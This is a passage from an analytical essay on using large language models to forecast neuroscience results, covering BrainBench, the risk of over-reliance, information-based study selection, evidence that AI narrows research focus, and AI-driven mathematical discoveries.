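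Explanations also have a practical use. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes an experiment in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. The model predicted the planets' positions very accurately, but when the researchers trained it further to infer the forces acting on the planets, its answers made no sense and implied different laws of gravity for different subsets of the data. It had learned rules of thumb that worked for the solar systems it had seen. Scientists choosing experiments often want to go beyond the conditions that earlier studies covered, where rules of thumb are most likely to fail. This experiment cannot show that LLMs trained on neuroscience papers have the same weakness, but BrainBench could not have detected it, because its items come from the ordinary output of a single journal.

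It is less clear that explanation will remain a human activity. The essay in The Transmitter calls it one "for now, at least", and AI already does some of the explaining. Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments* presents a method that condenses a predictive model of brain activity into a short statement of what each patch of cortex responds to. An LLM then writes stories designed to activate that patch, and volunteers listen to them in a scanner to test whether it responds as predicted. Luo and colleagues give no reason why experts should keep this role if such methods improve.

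In November 2024, the host of touchNEUROLOGY's podcast asked Love where the technology would lead over the next five years. Love called it foolhardy to predict that far ahead, but then said that within five years people would not be doing this kind of work alone. Love did not specify which tasks people would do, and this modest forecast could come true whether scientists treat LLMs as teammates or as tools. Love expressed a preference for individual scientists who are creative and connect the dots themselves, and said that the future Love predicted "isn't really the world I necessarily expected or wanted even", but that it made sense to start working on it now and try to make it better.

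## Over-reliance, sameness and missed discoveries

When Luo and colleagues proposed the tool, they warned that a laboratory that trusts forecasts too much could miss discoveries. Scientists may drop a study, they wrote, when their own prediction differs from an LLM's. Dropping it may be sensible, but the disagreement may also point to a gap or an error in the literature, in which case the study might produce a breakthrough. They added that people might see a result as a small advance if an LLM had predicted it with high confidence. The same passage appears in their earlier preprint, which names Luo and Love as the main writers.

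### When a scientist and a model disagree

The BrainBench averages give a rough idea of what a laboratory would lose by always siding with the model. Suppose an expert is right 63.4% of the time, a model is right 81.4% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They would disagree on about 42% of items, and the expert would be right in about 28% of those disagreements. That share would be slightly lower if both found some of the same items hard, and it would be half for a specialist as accurate as the model. These figures are only a rough proxy, because BrainBench's experts judged other people's studies, and nobody recorded what the original researchers had expected to find.

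When Smith asked about over-reliance, Luo answered that AI training data contain biases and that scientists must know when to accept or challenge a prediction. Luo did not explain how they would know. A model's confidence is only a partial guide, because it can be high where the literature is wrong.

Marco Marelli and five co-authors raise a related difficulty in *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), a collection of opposing position statements. They argue that users can't tell when or why LLMs will make errors, especially at the edges of knowledge, where the training text is probably less reliable. Scientists plan most new experiments at those edges.

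### Why models miss exceptions

A model will tend to miss exceptions even if its training goes perfectly. Training pushes an LLM to give each continuation a probability that matches how often that continuation follows similar text. If 95 out of 100 papers on similar experiments report an increase and five report a decrease, a well-trained model should give an increase a probability of about 95%. If it must pick one answer, it will pick the increase every time, so it will be right in 95% of cases and miss every decrease. It can do better only if something in the background or methods distinguishes the unusual cases. Love described the models similarly to touchNEUROLOGY, as "basically preferring things that follow the pattern".

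Each error on BrainBench marks a real result to which the model assigned a lower probability than to the invented one. The average model made about 37 errors on the 200 items. Some may be the kind of exception the team had in mind, while others may come from flawed studies or gaps in a model's training. Checking which of these results later held up, and which changed the field, would show whether models miss important findings more often than ordinary ones. A second model would rarely correct the first one's errors, because the same items tend to be hard for different models (their difficulty rankings correlate at 0.75).

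### Choosing for success or for information

Whether forecasts make research more cautious depends on the rule that a laboratory uses to choose studies. Information theory offers a way to compare rules. If a study has two possible results and a model gives one of them a probability of p, the expected information from running it, in bits, is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A fair coin toss yields one bit of information. A study with two possible results yields about 0.29 bits on average if the forecast gives the expected result a 95% chance, and about 0.99 bits if it gives it 55%. In the 95% study, the expected result provides only 0.07 bits. The unexpected result would provide 4.3 bits but should occur only once in twenty such studies. Three studies at 55% should yield about as much information as ten at 95%.

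A laboratory that wants publishable successes would choose the studies at 95%. If many laboratories did this, research would narrow towards questions that the literature has nearly settled. Choosing the studies at 55% would widen research by drawing scientists towards questions on which the literature conflicts or offers little evidence.

Under either rule, the laboratory would still drop the kind of study the team warns about. Suppose a scientist expects a result to which the model gives a probability of 5%. The study looks likely to fail, and its expected information is again only 0.29 bits, because the formula treats 5% and 95% alike. But if the scientist has reasons that the model lacks and puts the probability at 60%, the laboratory could average the two forecasts to get 32.5%, which raises the expected information to 0.91 bits. A laboratory that counts disagreement as uncertainty would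 therefore move such studies up its list instead of dropping them.

The formula also has a weakness, because it measures information about a study's outcome, and that outcome may reveal little about the world. Suppose a hypothesis is as likely to be true as false, and a weak study would detect a real effect 20% of the time and report an effect 5% of the time when there is none. The outcome carries 0.54 bits of information, but only 0.04 bits are about the hypothesis. If the study detected a real effect 80% of the time instead, it would provide 0.48 bits about the hypothesis. A laboratory that chose experiments only for their uncertain outcomes could therefore run many noisy ones.

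The calculation also requires reliable probabilities, which a gap in perplexity alone doesn't provide. If a model's 95% forecasts come true only 80% of the time, those studies yield an average of 0.72 bits each, and the laboratory will undervalue them.

### Love's remark about novelty

According to Times Higher Education's *AI better at predicting scientific results than humans* (2024), Love said the models' success also suggests that a great deal of science "is not truly novel" but fits patterns already in the literature, and wondered whether scientists explore enough. On the touchNEUROLOGY podcast, Love called the literature "somewhat redundant" and suggested that most published work may have been unnecessary because earlier findings pointed so strongly to the results.

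The BrainBench scores support a weaker claim. Choosing between two equally likely results involves one bit of uncertainty, and a forecaster who is right 81.4% of the time still leaves 0.69 bits, or somewhat less if the forecaster also reports a useful confidence. The models removed roughly a third of the uncertainty and left the rest to the experiments. Better models might remove more, so this doesn't prove that neuroscience is unpredictable. A paper can also be novel in its method or in the size of the effect it measures, which a two-option test mostly ignores. A predictable result can still be worth having if it confirms something scientists had only inferred.

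Press coverage of these points was uneven. Times Higher Education reported the risk that scientists will drop studies, and correctly credited Love with the remark about novelty. Lab News' *LLMs’ neuroscience predictions leave the experts trailing* presented Love's remark as a caution about the quality of research but left out the paper's warnings. The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes* covered both of the paper's warnings but credited Love's remark to Luo. It also reported that unexpected results "often lead to major breakthroughs". The team had written only that a study might lead to major breakthroughs if the model's forecast reflected a problem in the literature.

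### Whether research becomes more alike

The team's findings imply that forecasts could make research more uniform, though the 2024 paper contains no direct warning of this and Luo didn't mention it in the interview with Smith. If models share errors and favour results that fit the literature, laboratories that choose likely successes will tend to drop the same studies, even if they use different models.

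The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett made a broader version of this argument in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). They warn of scientific monocultures, in which the questions and methods best suited to AI crowd out the others. They argue that scientists may not notice this, because they can mistake the hypotheses that AI tools can test for all the hypotheses worth testing. In the collection by Binz and colleagues, Emily Bender, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West apply a similar argument to LLMs. If many scientists ask the same few models for a hypothesis or an experiment, they may keep getting similar answers, and science would lose the variety of ideas of a whole community.

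Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, looked for such narrowing in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise the use of AI from titles and abstracts, and it classified 310,957 papers, or 0.75%, as using AI. They used another model to place every paper in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together. They measured the breadth of a batch of papers by the distance from its centre to its farthest paper.

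By this measure, the typical batch of AI papers covered 4.63% less ground than the typical batch of other papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another. Hao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that researchers are crowding around popular problems without much exchange between them. Individual scientists who used AI, however, published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations.

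Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics that scientists study, but their comparison does not support a claim that strong. They compared AI papers with other papers, rather than science before AI with science after it. AI papers can cover a narrower range of topics than other papers without narrowing science as a whole, unless scientists write them in place of papers on other topics. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause. Most of the AI in their data is also older than LLMs, although a preliminary analysis of the newest papers gave similar results.

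Their proposed explanation matters more for Luo's tool than the percentage does. AI use concentrated where data were plentiful, while a topic's popularity and funding made almost no difference. An LLM that forecasts experiments also has the most data in well-studied areas, so its confident forecasts will probably cluster there. James Evans, one of the authors, wants AI designed to counter this tendency. His University of Chicago project page, *The Thrill of Surprise*, calls for systems "tuned to surprise" that gather new kinds of observation.

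Other evidence is more favourable to AI. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, analysed more than a million papers from 2004 to 2024 and scored each for creativity, defined as novelty combined with citations. Papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to score in the top tenth. When researchers applied existing AI as a tool, the gain came mainly from unusual combinations of existing knowledge. When they adapted AI to their own problem, they introduced more new concepts, measured by new phrases. This is compatible with the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found, because each paper can combine ideas in a new way while the papers as a group remain similar to one another. The finding is only an association, since inventive researchers may have been quicker to adopt AI.

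Neither study examined scientists who used an LLM to decide what to investigate. Ding and colleagues cite a study of grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health that comes closer, since a grant proposal is a research plan. Proposals written with AI assistance were more likely to win funding but resembled earlier research more closely, which gives some support to the worry about sameness.

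### Who should choose the questions

Binz and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether AI should choose research topics. Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman would reserve that choice for people, however capable AI becomes. They argue that whether a problem is interesting or significant depends on values that change over time, and point out that scientists no longer study homosexuality as a disorder or genetics from the standpoint of eugenics. Eric Schulz and co-authors would let an AI system choose topics, within legal and ethical rules, if it had proved good at picking fruitful ones, because people also find it hard to tell in advance which directions will be fruitful.

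Luo's proposal gives the model a smaller role than Schulz's group would allow. The model only estimates outcomes, so people formally still judge importance, as Botvinick and Gershman want. In practice, a funder with a thousand proposals and a forecast for each might start ranking them by forecast. Schulz's condition of a proven record is reasonable, but the record would have to measure something other than how often the system picked studies that succeeded, because a system judged that way would learn to pick safe ones.

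### Discoveries in mathematics

LLMs can do more than favour the familiar, at least in mathematics, where they helped make new discoveries in 2026. Luo and colleagues had expected mathematics to benefit less from their approach than fields that rely on pattern-based reasoning, because mathematicians depend heavily on logical deduction. AI has since settled some of the most famous open problems in the field. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, describes the best systems as "superhuman" at solving such problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

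These systems construct an argument step by step, and a computer can often check the result, whereas BrainGPT and the other models tested on BrainBench only scored finished abstracts. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 42% of the 372 results that OpenAI released in October came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Because the methods differ, the team's expectation about its own method could still be right, but the mathematical results show that AI can go well beyond predicting what the literature makes likely.

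They also complicate Love's contrast between novel work and work that follows existing patterns. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a comment by the mathematician Roman Sauer, who had developed a technique for replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. OpenAI's system used the technique, and two papers based on it, to solve two problems that Sauer considered as far apart as they could be. The technique and papers were already in the literature, but the way the system combined them astonished Sauer, who called the solutions "deeply creative".

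Cost is another difference between the fields. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and that each result took about three hours of computing, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. When attempts are that cheap and a computer can check the answers, nobody needs to forecast which problems the model will solve. A neuroscience laboratory cannot run 4,000 experiments in the hope that 372 will work, so it has much more use for forecasts.

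In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Luo's proposal involves both. A forecast can be verified once someone has run the experiment, and developers can train models on the outcomes. Choosing which experiments to fund is open-ended, because nobody sees the results of the studies that a laboratory turned down. A tool could therefore become better at forecasting while its users learned little about whether it had improved their choices.

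People also disagree about how much AI can speed up science as a whole. *Advancing the Scientific Method with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, May 2025) started from the premise that AI had so far had little effect on fundamental science, meaning the discovery of new principles or laws. The mathematical results have since made part of that judgment out of date, although a theorem is not a law of nature. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in OpenAI's papers could find many more uses for them, and he sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of research.

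In *AI won’t fix a broken system*, the neuroscientist and journalist Tim Requarth objects to treating AI as a "magic accelerant", and borrows a comparison with adding lanes to a motorway when a tollbooth is causing the delay. Luo's tool addresses one constraint, the cost of experiments, but doesn't change the rewards that influence scientists' choices. A junior researcher who needs a publication before a contract ends has good reason to pick the study forecast at 95%, even if the field would learn more from the one at 55%.
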